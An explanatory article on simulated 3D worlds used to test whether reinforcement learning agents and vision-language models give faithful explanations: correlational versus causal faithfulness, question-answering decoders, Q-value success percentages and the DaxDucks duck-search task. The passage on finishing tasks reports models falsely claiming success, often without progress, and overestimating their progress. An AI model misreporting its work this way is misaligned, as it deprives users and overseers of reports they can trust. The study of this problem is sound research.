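# Simulated environments for testing whether reinforcement learning agents can explain their behaviour

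## What it means for an agent to explain itself, and why this is tested in simulators

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a numerical score guides the training. Such agents play games, drive simulated cars and move robot arms, but their decisions come from neural networks containing millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read the reasons for a decision from those numbers. One remedy is to have the agent state its reasons in words. This is easy to arrange, but it is much harder to find out whether the words have anything to do with the behaviour. To test this, researchers build simulated worlds, most of them three-dimensional, in which they know every fact and can change any of them.

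### Observation, action, reward and memory

As an example, an agent starts in the corridor of a simulated flat, with a kitchen on the left and a study on the right, and has to reach a kettle in one of those two rooms. At every time step it receives only a camera image, its *observation*, and picks one *action*: step forward, turn left or turn right. Touching the kettle earns a *reward* of 1 and ends the run, or *episode*. Nothing else earns a reward. The *policy* is the learned rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it observes and remembers, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward.

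Most methods count a late reward for less than an early one. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of waiting, so that the return from time t is

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example that applies to the flat. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent doesn't need to be told to take the shorter route.

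Now suppose the agent looks into the kitchen, finds no kettle and steps back into the corridor. It sees the same image as at the start, but the right action has changed. This problem is called *partial observability*. The camera shows only part of the world, so many situations can produce the same view. A policy that uses only the latest image has to treat both moments alike. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which is to estimate the hidden state of the world from the whole history of observations, using a recurrent network to compress that history into a set of internal numbers. These numbers are the agent's *memory state*. At each step, the network computes a new memory state m(t+1) from the new observation x(t+1) and the previous memory state m(t), and the policy chooses an action based on m(t+1).

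An ideal memory would hold a probability for every possible state of the world. Suppose the kettle is equally likely to be in either room, and an agent looking in the kitchen would spot it nine times out of ten if it were there. If the agent looks once and doesn't see it, Bayes' rule puts the probability that it is in the kitchen at 0.05 / 0.55, or one in eleven. Murphy notes that exact updating is intractable in general, so a trained network can only approximate it, and ordinary training does not determine what each internal number represents. Researchers use the term *beliefs* to mean the information about the unseen world stored somewhere in the agent's memory state.

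### Who is doing the explaining

An agent turns right, towards the study. Someone asks why, and the answer "The kettle is in the study" appears on a screen. The answer could have three quite different origins.

A sentence explaining an agent's behaviour may come from the agent itself, if the network that chooses its movements also outputs words. It may instead come from a *decoder*, a network that researchers train to translate the agent's memory state into words or labels. *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (2020) describes a decoder that uses the internal state of an agent in a 3D world to answer English questions. The training signal stops at the decoder, so the agent does not change. The sentence may also come from an outsider, either a person who has watched a few episodes or a program. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026)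 study systems in which a language model picks analysis tools, runs them on another agent's policy and writes up the results. The taxonomy in *TREX* (2026) distinguishes *post-hoc* explanations, which are made for a finished agent, from *intrinsic* ones, where engineers build the agent from parts simple enough to read, such as a decision tree.

A *self-explanation* is a statement that the agent itself produces about the beliefs, goals or reasons behind its actions. This excludes a decoder's output, which is more like a measurement of the agent than a statement by it, and the outsider's account, which is someone else's theory. But if engineers feed the decoder's words back into the agent as input at the next time step, and train the agent to use them, the words help produce its behaviour, and it makes sense to treat them as the agent's own. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) build such a loop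 in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* and call the result a self-model.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have better access to their own workings than an outsider has. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt it, because the process that generates an answer also generates the explanation and has no information about itself to draw on. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that models have some self-knowledge that external explainers cannot replicate. Whichever view is right, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-CTRL* that a language model learns to talk about its behaviour in one context and to behave in another, and that ordinary training does nothing to make the two agree. The kettle agent is in the same position if it receives one reward for reaching the kettle and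 another for good-sounding sentences. It could receive both in full with sentences unrelated to where it goes.

### Four measures of an explanation

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation sounds, whether or not it is true of the agent. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for ratings or comparing the explanation with one a person wrote. The result depends on whom they ask. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a medical explanation whose technical terms impress a layperson, while a doctor sees the flaw in the reasoning. These measurements don't depend on how the agent works, so "The kettle is in the study" would get the same rating even if the agent had turned right because of a fault that makes it always turn right.

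*Faithfulness* concerns the match between the explanation and whatever produces the behaviour, and Roy and colleagues split it in two. *Correlational faithfulness* is the degree to which an agent's behaviour matches its explanation when nobody interferes. *Causal faithfulness* is the degree to which behaviour follows the explanation when someone changes the explanation from outside. If z is the reported value and z′ a different one that the researcher puts in its place, the two can be written as

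correlational: P(behaviour fits z | the agent reports z)

causal: P(behaviour fits z′ | the researcher sets the report to z′)

The change is an *intervention*, a deliberate alteration of one part of the agent or its world with everything else held fixed.

Two hypothetical agents show how much the two scores can differ. Agent A's memory state records which room the kettle is probably in. Its policy and a speech module that prints the room's name both take their input from the memory state. Agent B's speech module works the same way, but its policy takes the printed name as input and has no other source for the kettle's location. Researchers run each agent for 100 episodes without interfering, then for 100 more in which they replace the printed name with that of the other room just before the agent sets off.

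| | Untouched report: trips to the room named | Replaced report: trips to the room newly named |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Agent B | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Agent A passes the correlational test perfectly and fails the causal one completely, because its words and movements both depend on the memory state but the words don't affect the movements. Its report is still accurate about what the memory state contains, but it gives an observer less information than it seems to, because the speech module and the policy learned separately to interpret that state. In an unfamiliar flat, either one may go wrong without the other. With agent B, an observer can check the link between words and movements on the spot by changing the word and watching what happens. Roy and colleagues think this check is most useful when conditions differ from those in training. Both scores also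 need a baseline, because with two rooms, a report chosen by coin toss matches the agent's destination half the time.

An intervention can also alter the world and leave the report alone. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, use the example of a car that changes lanes and gives a fallen tree as its reason. If the tree is the reason, the car should drive straight on when the tree is removed from the same scene. This edit tests whether the behaviour depends on the tree. It does not show that the behaviour depends on the report, since agent A, too, would go to the other room if it saw the kettle there. The literature's terms do not always distinguish these two questions. Foutter and colleagues distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which an observer can assess from recorded explanations and actions, from mechanistic faithfulness, which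 requires interventions on the stated reasoning. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) instead divides the field into explanatory and causal faithfulness.

*Simulation accuracy* is the share of predictions drawn from an explanation that match what the agent does in unseen situations. "Simulation" here means an observer working out in advance what the agent will do, not a simulated world. In the procedure of Kim and colleagues, a language model reads the explanation and writes five test cases, each with a claim, an edit to the situation and the action that should follow. The researchers then run the real policy on each edited situation. Four correct predictions out of five give a score of 0.8. For the kettle agent, the explanation "it goes to whichever room it has not yet searched" implies that if the agent first looks into an empty study, it should then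 head for the kitchen.

This measure rewards explanations that make definite claims, which is the main attraction of judging an explanation by whether it lets an outsider predict behaviour, as Pres and colleagues do. It has two weaknesses. An explanation that makes only a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a broad policy, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. An observer may also predict well without an explanation, for example because most agents in a flat with a kettle will walk towards it. Mayne and colleagues correct for this second weakness by having observers predict with and without the explanation, and dividing the improvement by the largest improvement possible. An observer whose accuracy rises from 60 to 70 per cent has gained 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, which gives a score of 0.25. Even a perfect score does not show whether the explanation plays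 any part in producing the behaviour, since both Agent A's reports and an outsider's theory could earn one.

### What a simulator provides

The simulator stores the exact positions of the kettle and the agent in the simulated flat, the layout of the walls and every image the agent has received. These facts are the *ground truth*, which the agent may not have. Researchers can use them to mark the agent's report right or wrong without a human judge. Ground truth alone does not show why the agent turned right. To show this, the designer has to build the task so that only one belief explains a given movement, as Roy and colleagues do in a search task with four ducks.

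Causal tests also need two runs that differ in only one respect, which is very hard to achieve with real robots. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) lists object placement, arm precision, sensor noise, lighting and human intervention as things that vary between supposedly identical trials. In a simulator, a researcher can restore the start of an episode, move the kettle from the study to the kitchen, leave every other object where it was, and run the episode again. The researcher can also edit the agent's memory state and its report mid-episode, because both are numbers in the same computer. *Unity* (2018), which presents a game engine as a research platform, includes this sort of control, during development and while the simulation runs, among the things a simulator must offer.

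Repeating a simulated run exactly takes some care. *Gym-Ignition* (2019) identifies two common obstacles: random number generators, and running the simulated world and the program that controls it as separate client and server, as many simulators do. The agent also adds randomness if it samples its actions from the policy's probabilities. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise the same difficulty for language models, which can give different answers and explanations for an identical input, so a single run is weak evidence.

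Where chance remains, researchers can reduce its effect by running many episodes. A score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points with 100 episodes, and about one point with 10,000. Running a physical robot 10,000 times to test one sentence of explanation is impractical, but simulators are fast, and researchers can run many copies side by side. *Habitat* (2019), which describes a simulator for indoor navigation, reports rendering more than 10,000 frames a second on a single graphics processor. Simulators also let the agent fail safely. To find out whether a driving agent brakes because of the pedestrian it mentions, researchers have to remove the pedestrian, or remove the mention and leave the pedestrian in the road. The second test would be unsafe on a real street because the agent might not brake.

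The first-person view also matters because it lets the agent's beliefs differ from the facts. If an agent sees everything, the two nearly always coincide, and a test can hardly distinguish a report of what the agent believes from a report of what is true. An agent that sees a whole chessboard and correctly reports where the queen stands, for example, may only be describing its input. The kettle agent in the corridor sees neither the kettle nor most of the flat, so its report has to draw on memory, which can be out of date. Suppose the agent sees the kettle in the study and returns to the corridor, and the researcher then moves the kettle to the kitchen without the agent seeing. The agent still heads for the study. The report "the kettle is in the study" would now be false but would accurately describe the agent's belief, while "the kettle is in the kitchen" would be true but wouldn't explain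 why the agent is heading for the study.

### Models that write before they act

Much recent work on stated reasons concerns *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and text and output movements of a robot or vehicle. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works from this field. Engineers usually take a model already trained on images and text from the web and fine-tune it on robot data to output actions. At each step the model receives one or more images, an instruction such as "fetch the kettle" and, for robot arms, readings of the arm's joints. Many of these models, especially those for robot arms, return a short sequence of movements instead of a single one. Most keep no record of earlier observations, partly because long histories take a lot of computation to process and partly because policies trained on them can come to rely on cues that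 do not cause the right action. The models do retain general knowledge from their earlier training. A model that has learned that kettles are found in kitchens can give that sensible reason whether or not it influenced where the robot went.

Some of these models write a *reasoning trace*, a text that comes before the action and that papers also call a chain of thought. According to *VLA-Thinker* (2026), such a text typically analyses the goal of the task, what the camera shows, how the objects relate to one another and what subgoals might help. Since the agent produces it, a trace that gives reasons for the coming action counts as a self-explanation. Its place before the action makes it look like a cause, but Foutter and colleagues write the model's working as a product that shows why this does not follow. With o for the observation, z for the trace and a for the action,

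π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) · π(z | o)

The action depends on the trace and also directly on the observation. A model can therefore compute its movement from the image without using the text it has just written, in which case the text is a rationalisation even if it always matches the movement. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Reasoning to Action* that most designs supply the trace as context and leave the model to learn the connection between trace and action from examples, so it may also describe a suitable motion and then make a different one.

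Vision-language-action models typically learn first by imitation, without a reward. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the actions in a large set of recorded demonstrations (*RL²-VLA*, 2026). The model can then be adapted to a particular task with more expert demonstrations or with reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in an environment and receives a reward based on the results (*Beyond Imitation*, 2026). For models with reasoning traces, Foutter and colleagues describe a standard sequence of imitation on annotated demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning on a task-level goal, such as a small distance between the model's planned path and an expert's. Some newer methods also reward agreement between text and movement; Zhang and colleagues score each candidate movement against the motion and end point specified in the trace. Under the standard sequence,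 though, the reward applies only to the path, so it shapes the trace only through whatever effect the trace has on the action. If the action does not depend on the trace, the driving can improve while the stated reasons stay the same or get worse.

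## Reading answers out of an agent without changing it

An agent trained by reinforcement learning acquires skills, but it is harder to tell whether it also acquires facts, such as the colour of a chair it passed twenty seconds ago, because its training never requires it to state any. Das, Carnevale and colleagues tested this in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (2020). They let an agent explore a simulated room, trained a decoder to answer English questions from the agent's memory state, and checked the answers against the simulator's record of the room. Earlier researchers had read facts such as position and orientation out of agents, but they needed a separate network for each. This decoder takes the question as an input, so a single network can cover every topic.

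### The room and its questions

Das and colleagues built an L-shaped room in the Unity game engine. At the start of each episode, the simulator places 2 to 20 objects of random colour and size at random positions in the room. The objects come in 10 colours and 50 shapes, including a chair, a teddy and a rubber duck. The agent receives a small first-person image at each step and can walk, turn, look up or down and pick things up. An episode lasts 900 steps, or 30 seconds. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches an object it has not yet visited, and once it has visited them all, the rewards become available again. This encourages the agent to explore the whole room, but the colour of an object does not affect its score.

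The simulator also generates the questions. It fills in nine templates, such as "What is the colour of the [shape]?", from the list of objects it has placed, and keeps only questions with a single right answer. For instance, before asking for the colour of the cushion near the bed, it checks that only one cushion is near the bed. If not, it rearranges the objects. The two templates about neighbouring objects alone allow 49,500 different question-answer pairs.

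The decoder is a recurrent network. It starts from the agent's memory state m(t), takes in the question, runs for 12 internal steps and gives a probability for every one-word answer in its vocabulary. The simulator supplies the right answer, and the decoder's error is

L = −log p(right answer | question, m(t))

Training reduces L by adjusting weights along its gradient, which records how L changes as each weight changes. The memory state depends on the agent's own weights θ, so ordinary training would adjust those as well, by way of

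∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂m(t) · ∂m(t)/∂θ

Das and colleagues stop the gradient at the agent's memory state, m(t), so training on the questions changes only the decoder's weights. If the gradient went through, the agent would learn to store whatever it needed to answer the questions, and a high score would show only that agents can learn to answer questions. With the gradient stopped, the decoder can use only what the agent stored while learning to explore. They score answers at the last step of an episode, when the object asked about is often out of view.

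### Three agents with the same reward

The plain agent learns from the reward alone. The other two also learn to predict what they will see. In both, an extra network starts from the memory state, receives the actions the agent takes next, and predicts up to 16 steps ahead. The gradient from this prediction task does reach the agent, so it shapes the memory.

CPC|A (action-conditional contrastive predictive coding) only requires the network to distinguish the true future view from views taken from other episodes, whereas SimCore requires it to generate the future image pixel by pixel.

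Two other systems are included for comparison. One receives blank images, so its score shows how well a decoder can guess from the wording of the question. The other lets the decoder's gradient through to the agent, so its score indicates roughly how hard the questions are for an agent that trains on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with margins of mostly two to four points.

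| Example question | Blank images | Plain agent | CPC | SimCore | Gradient let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the red object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| What is the colour of the chair? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a cushion? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many chairs are there? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| How many blue objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| Are there as many of these as of those? (two templates) | 49, 70 | 53, 70 | 50, 70 | 56, 73 | 51, 76 |
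| What is the red object near the table? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| What is the colour of the chair near the table? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| All questions | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

The decoder answers about twice as many questions correctly from SimCore's memory as from that of either other agent, and the gap is very large for shapes and colours. Lack of exposure cannot explain the gap, because all three agents explored well and visited every object more than once. The plain agent's decoder was not too weak either. Its accuracy stayed at chance however many internal steps it ran, while SimCore's rose up to 12 steps and then fell.

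The blank-image column is as important as SimCore's. A score of 70 per cent on one of the comparison templates is unimpressive, because a decoder with no view of the room gets it too. On counting, the plain agent beats the blank images by 10 to 14 points. It might do so by keeping a rough tally of rewards, since it receives its latest reward as an input and a fuller room is more likely to contain several chairs.

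CPC|A's memory allowed a better reconstruction of the room's floor plan than the plain agent's did, yet the question decoder could extract almost nothing from it. One possible explanation is that CPC|A learns to tell true views from false ones, which may need only a few cues, while drawing the view requires the colour and shape of whatever is in it. The experiment does not isolate the reason. A low score is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because the memory may hold it in a form that this decoder cannot read.

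A decoder with enough weights could also memorise its training questions. To test for this, Das and colleagues withheld certain combinations of colour and shape. For example, the decoder might train on rooms with a blue car and rooms with a green table, then be tested on a blue table. With SimCore's memory, it scored somewhat lower on new combinations than on familiar ones, but still far above chance. The decoder therefore handles colour and shape as separate attributes. This is only circumstantial evidence that the agent's memory also separates them, as Das and colleagues acknowledge. The three agents ranked in the same order in a second simulator, DeepMind Lab, with a rectangular room and the same training settings.

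### A drone that puts percentages on its choices

A memory state may contain much that is irrelevant to the agent's next move. Another approach starts with the numbers the agent uses to choose that move. Many agents learn a *Q-value* for each action, an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if they take it, and then pick the action with the highest Q-value. Most people would learn nothing from "I went left because the Q-value was 0.74", so *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to convert Q-values into probabilities of success.

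Suppose the only reward is R, at the goal, n steps away. Discounting shrinks it by a factor γ at every step, so

Q ≈ R · γⁿ, and therefore n ≈ log_γ(Q / R)

The Q-value thus contains an estimate of the distance to the goal. A second formula converts this into a percentage,

P ≈ (1 − σ) · (½ · log₁₀(Q / R) + 1)

where σ allows for moves that go astray at random, and the program cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. An action whose Q-value equals the full reward gets 100 per cent, and one worth a tenth of it gets 50. Nothing in the formula measures how often the agent fails. With γ = 0.9 and no random moves, each additional step costs about 2.3 percentage points, so a robot that reaches its goal every time but needs 20 steps would report a 54 per cent chance of success.

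Cruz and colleagues checked the formula in a simulated building with six rooms, where a robot has to reach a table and fails if it takes an exit first. For each action in each room, they counted how often the robot took it and what share of those times the episode ended at the table. For the three actions available in the starting room, the formula's percentages typically differed from these counts by 7 to 10 percentage points, while a deliberately noisy copy of the counts differed by 13 to 16. The formula agrees with the counts partly because Cruz and colleagues chose its constants, ½ and 1, to make the curve fit the results of their other methods.

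*Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter, 2022) applies the formula to a drone in Webots, a free robot simulator. The drone looks for a mailbox that appears at a random place in a square 40 metres wide. It receives its own coordinates and its distance from the mailbox, but not the mailbox's direction, and moves one metre at a time in one of four directions. It earns 100 points for finding the mailbox and loses 100 for trying to leave the square. Each move also earns a point if it brings the drone closer to the mailbox and loses a point if it doesn't. A template then turns the percentages into a sentence explaining that the drone moved left because this had a 97 per cent chance of success, compared with 88 per cent for moving right.

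Penalties make some Q-values negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm. Schroeter and colleagues therefore rescale the values at each location so that the lowest one recorded there becomes 0 and the highest becomes close to the full reward. As a result, a high figure no longer means that the agent is likely to succeed. If every action at some location had a value between −90 and −80, the best of them would still be given a chance of nearly 100 per cent. Schroeter and colleagues concede that this could make an agent that has failed to learn the task report high chances of success. They attribute the high figures in their own results to the simplicity of the task, but the rescaling also raises them, since a value halfway between the lowest and the highest becomes 85 per cent.

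Their check was much looser than the one in the six rooms. Near the bottom-right corner of the square, the mailbox usually lies further forward or to the left, so those two moves should receive higher percentages than the others, and they did. In a second task, where a new mailbox appears whenever the drone finds one, the order was reversed near the opposite corner, as expected. They did not count actual successes, although they could have used the simulator to put the drone back at the same spot, force each of the four moves in turn and record how many runs ended at the mailbox.

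The sentence about moving left has an advantage over a decoder's answer because it is based on the Q-values, which determine the move. It also always agrees with the drone's preferred action, because the formula rescales the Q-values without changing their order. But it doesn't explain why the value for moving left was high. Near a corner, an agent that had learned where mailboxes tend to be would produce much the same sentence as one that had learned only to keep away from the edge.

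### Asking agents whether they have finished

Many of the agents researchers test in simulated homes in 2026 are vision-language models, general-purpose systems that take images and text as input and write text. Researchers prompt such a model to control a simulated body by writing commands. The model needs no decoder because it can answer questions itself, and what it writes counts as a statement by the agent.

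The closest successor to the Unity questions is the test in *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026). While a model carries out household chores, the program interrupts it with questions about its current episode, such as whether the last action worked or what remains to be done, and checks the answers against the simulator's state. Ten models answered between 38.6 and 67.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while people answered about 97 per cent correctly.

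Users usually care most about an agent's claim that the job is done. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 vision-language models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding an object, turning on a lamp or moving something out of the way. At each step, the model receives only a first-person image. It is not told whether an action has worked, because it could then just repeat that signal. To finish, it must submit a report with a status such as "success", "fail" or "open". The program then gives one score for whether the world is in the required state and another for whether the report is also correct.

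ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 and the open model InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state about equally often, in 40.4 and 39.9 per cent of episodes. When a correct report was also required, the figures were 37.1 and 17.4 per cent. InternVL often achieved the goal but kept going until it ran out of steps. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ended 54 per cent of its episodes with a false report, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 ended 70 per cent that way. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, between 65 and 88 per cent of false claims of success came when the model had made no progress. The test cannot show whether the model misjudged the situation or simply used the report as a way to stop.

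Newer models do better, though the tasks differ. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot, and compared each model's final report with the result from a hidden checker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported success in 57 of 75 attempts, and 54 of those reports (95 per cent) were correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reported success 49 times and was correct in 36 (73 per cent), the same percentage as in a second set-up with that model. When GPT-6 Astra failed and reported an outcome, it reported the failure in 14 of 17 cases, compared with 14 of 27 for Claude Opus 5.

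Asking an agent for reports throughout a task can show where its account of events went wrong, which a single verdict at the end does not. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for progress reports before, during and after each task, while the simulator occasionally made an action fail or undid an earlier step. Late in the tasks, the models overestimated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. In one episode, the simulator made the agent drop a piece of bread it was supposed to eat. The bread was lying in full view on the floor, but the model inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88 per cent confidence.

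### Information present and information used

All of these tests compare an answer with the world, so they don't show whether the agent uses the information behind the answer. The Unity decoder names the chair's colour correctly 81 per cent of the time, so SimCore's memory must contain information about colour, but the agent may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining neural networks, points out that a network can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. In the Unity room, the reward never depends on colour, and the plain agent explored well with a memory from which the decoder could extract no colours. SimCore collected more reward, so learning to predict probably helped it get around, but the colours may still have been a by-product of having to draw the next image.

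Experiments on other networks confirm the gap between what a decoder can find in a network and what the network uses. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which Ravichander and colleagues decoded, with high accuracy, properties that a model did not need for its task. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene. In amnesic probing, also from 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a decoder had found and measured how much the network's behaviour changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that the decoder's accuracy was a poor guide to the importance of the information.

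An intervention can sometimes show that a network uses the information decoded from it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues decoded the position of the pieces from its internal state. When they then edited that state to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. Das and colleagues made no such edit, so their results don't show whether SimCore's agent would move differently if it lost its memory of the colours.

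The reports of finished tasks have a similar limit, because a true report may have played no part in the earlier actions. In one relevant intervention, Wei and colleagues told the models after each action whether it had worked, which raised success rates by 6.8 to 12.4 percentage points. Telling them the true state of every visible object added only 2.1 to 3.6 points. The models evidently act on correct information about outcomes when given it, but this does not establish that they act on their own reports.

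The words produced by a decoder like the one in the Unity room cannot affect the agent's movements, because the agent never receives them. Such answers fail the test of causal faithfulness however accurate they are, as do the room names that agent A prints. Roy and colleagues use decoders of this kind as the baseline in their duck task.

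## A search task built so that the right explanation is known

In the 2020 Unity room, a chair's colour did not affect the agent's reward, so a correct answer about the chair revealed little about why the agent moved as it did. Explanations are easier to test in a world where the agent's beliefs determine where it goes. Roy and colleagues at DeepMind built such a world, called DaxDucks.

### Five rooms and four ducks

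The task takes place in a virtual building with a middle room and four outer rooms, each with walls of a different colour. The layout never changes. A duck sits in the centre of each outer room. The four ducks look the same and differ only in their tags, which are the nonsense words dax, gavagai, kleeg and plork.

The agent starts each trial in the middle room, facing a random direction, with a text instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." At every step it receives a first-person image and some text. To read a duck's tag, it has to enter an outer room and turn until the duck is in the centre of its view. A line such as "This is a kleeg." then appears. Touching any duck ends the trial, but only the right duck earns a reward. The next trial begins with a new random instruction. Before each new trial, the simulator shuffles the tags among the ducks with probability 0.1, and the agent discovers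 a shuffle only when it finds an unexpected tag. An episode lasts 5,000 steps, so the number of trials varies.

Four tags can occupy four rooms in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 arrangements. A shuffle happens with probability 0.1 per trial, or once every 10 trials on average. Fully trained agents collect a return of about 200 per 5,000-step episode. If each correct duck is worth 1, they earn a reward every 25 steps, so a shuffle happens roughly every 250 steps, or 20 times an episode. A random shuffle puts any given tag back in its old room one time in four, so the chance that a particular tag has moved when a new trial begins is 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5 per cent.

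### One shuffle, step by step

Suppose the outer rooms are red, blue, green and yellow. The agent has just worked out that the dax is in the red room, the gavagai in the blue, the kleeg in the green and the plork in the yellow. It touches a duck, the trial ends, and this time the simulator shuffles the tags. The gavagai is now in the red room, the plork in the blue, the dax in the green and the kleeg in the yellow. The new instruction is "Collect a gavagai."

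The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a perfect reasoner with the agent's memories would assign to the gavagai being in each room.

| Moment | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow | Arrangements still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial starts | 2.5 | 92.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 24 |
| Blue room: "This is a plork." | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 6 |
| Green room: "This is a dax." | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
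| Red room: "This is a gavagai." | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At the start, the probability that the tag is in the blue room is 0.9 + 0.1 × ¼, because the tag stays there if there is no shuffle and may return there if there is one. The agent should therefore walk to the blue room. The right explanation for doing so is "the gavagai is in the blue room", even though that statement is false.

The plork in the blue room proves that the tags have been shuffled, since nothing else moves them. The agent should now give up its belief about the gavagai, and also its beliefs about the kleeg and the dax, even though it has not looked into their old rooms. By the last row, it knows without looking that the kleeg is in the yellow room, because every other room is taken.

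If the agent had instead found the gavagai in its usual place, the blue room, the probability of a shuffle would have dropped from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent (0.025 / 0.925), and the agent could have relied more on the rest of its map. A trained network will only approximate these figures, but they show what a good report of its beliefs would look like at each moment.

### What each feature is for

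Roy and colleagues had four aims: a good policy should be easy to learn, the highest rewards should require the agent to keep and update beliefs, the simulator should supply data for training the agent's reports, and the reports should be checkable for faithfulness.

The fixed layout and small number of ducks make the task easier to learn, which matters because the movements of an agent that has not mastered the task are weak evidence of its beliefs. A standard agent with an ordinary recurrent memory reached its maximum return after 12 to 48 hours of training, with 4,096 copies collecting experience in parallel.

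Tasks with made-up words can be much harder than this. In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, 2020), agents looked at three different objects in a 3D room and received a nonsense name for each. The simulator then moved the objects and told the agent which one to pick up. After a billion training steps, an agent with the same kind of recurrent memory chose correctly 33 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Agents with a different type of memory, and extra training in reconstructing what they had seen and read, reached 98 per cent. Those agents had to connect a name with an object's appearance, which is probably harder than connecting it with a room of a known colour, as in DaxDucks.

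The agent needs memory because the middle room looks the same wherever the tags are. An agent that forgot everything between trials would have to look into 2.5 rooms, on average, to find the right duck. An agent that starts with a complete map needs about 1.15, because it finds the duck in the first room 92.5 per cent of the time and otherwise needs three rooms on average.

A task can hide information without testing memory. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, examined popular tasks in which simulated walking robots receive only their positions or only their velocities. More often than not, agents with memory and partial information did better than agents with full information and no memory, so missing information was not the main difficulty. They recommend comparing agents that have more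 and less information, with everything else roughly equal, and using the task as a memory test only if there is a clear gap in performance. DaxDucks makes a similar comparison easy. Roy and colleagues ran trained agents with the tags either shuffled before every trial or never shuffled, to measure how much reward an agent earns with the least and the most knowledge of where the tags are.

The simulator has the location of every tag at every step, so a program can produce the data for training the reports, and no person has to write explanations. The program can output a sentence, such as "The gavagai is in the red room", or a list that gives a room for each of the four tags.

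However, these labels record the state of the world rather than the agent's beliefs. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about what produced the data from ground truth about what drives the model. *AttributionLab* (2023) cautions that even when researchers design a dataset so that certain features determine the answer, the network may use others. In the example above, the label is "red" from the moment of the shuffle, but the agent has every reason to believe "blue" until it reads the plork's tag.

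Training on such labels can still produce reports of belief, because the agent cannot predict a shuffle. Suppose the training penalty is the usual −log q, where q is the probability that the report gives to the tag's true room. At the start of a trial, an agent that reports 92.5 per cent for the old room and 2.5 per cent for each of the others has an average penalty of 0.35, while an overconfident agent that reports 99.7 and 0.1 per cent has an average penalty of 0.52. The average penalty is lowest when the reported probabilities match the real odds given what the agent remembers. The labels push the report towards what a well-informed observer in the agent's position would believe, but they cannot ensure that the policy acts on the same belief.

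To check that, Roy and colleagues use the agent's choice of room. The instruction fixes the goal, so the agent's belief about where the duck is should determine where it goes. Whenever the agent is in the middle room, they compare its report with the outer room it visits next, whether or not that room contains the right duck. A random report would match one time in four. The agent has a strong incentive to go straight to the room it thinks is right, because with the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, a reward 25 steps away is worth 0.28 and one 50 steps away only 0.08.

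Psychologists also infer beliefs from behaviour when they study infants and animals, which cannot report what they believe. In one classic design, the experimenter hides a reward in a cup, and the subject shows where it thinks the reward is by where it searches. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a 3D simulator for running such experiments on artificial agents. In DaxDucks, the agent also gives a report, which can be compared with its search.

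The comparison covers only the tag in the instruction, so the agent's reports on the other three tags go unchecked in that trial. Even a perfectly honest agent would also score below 100 per cent. Once it has found the plork in the blue room, it should give each of the other rooms one chance in three, so its report will only weakly favour whichever room it enters next.

### What would spoil the test

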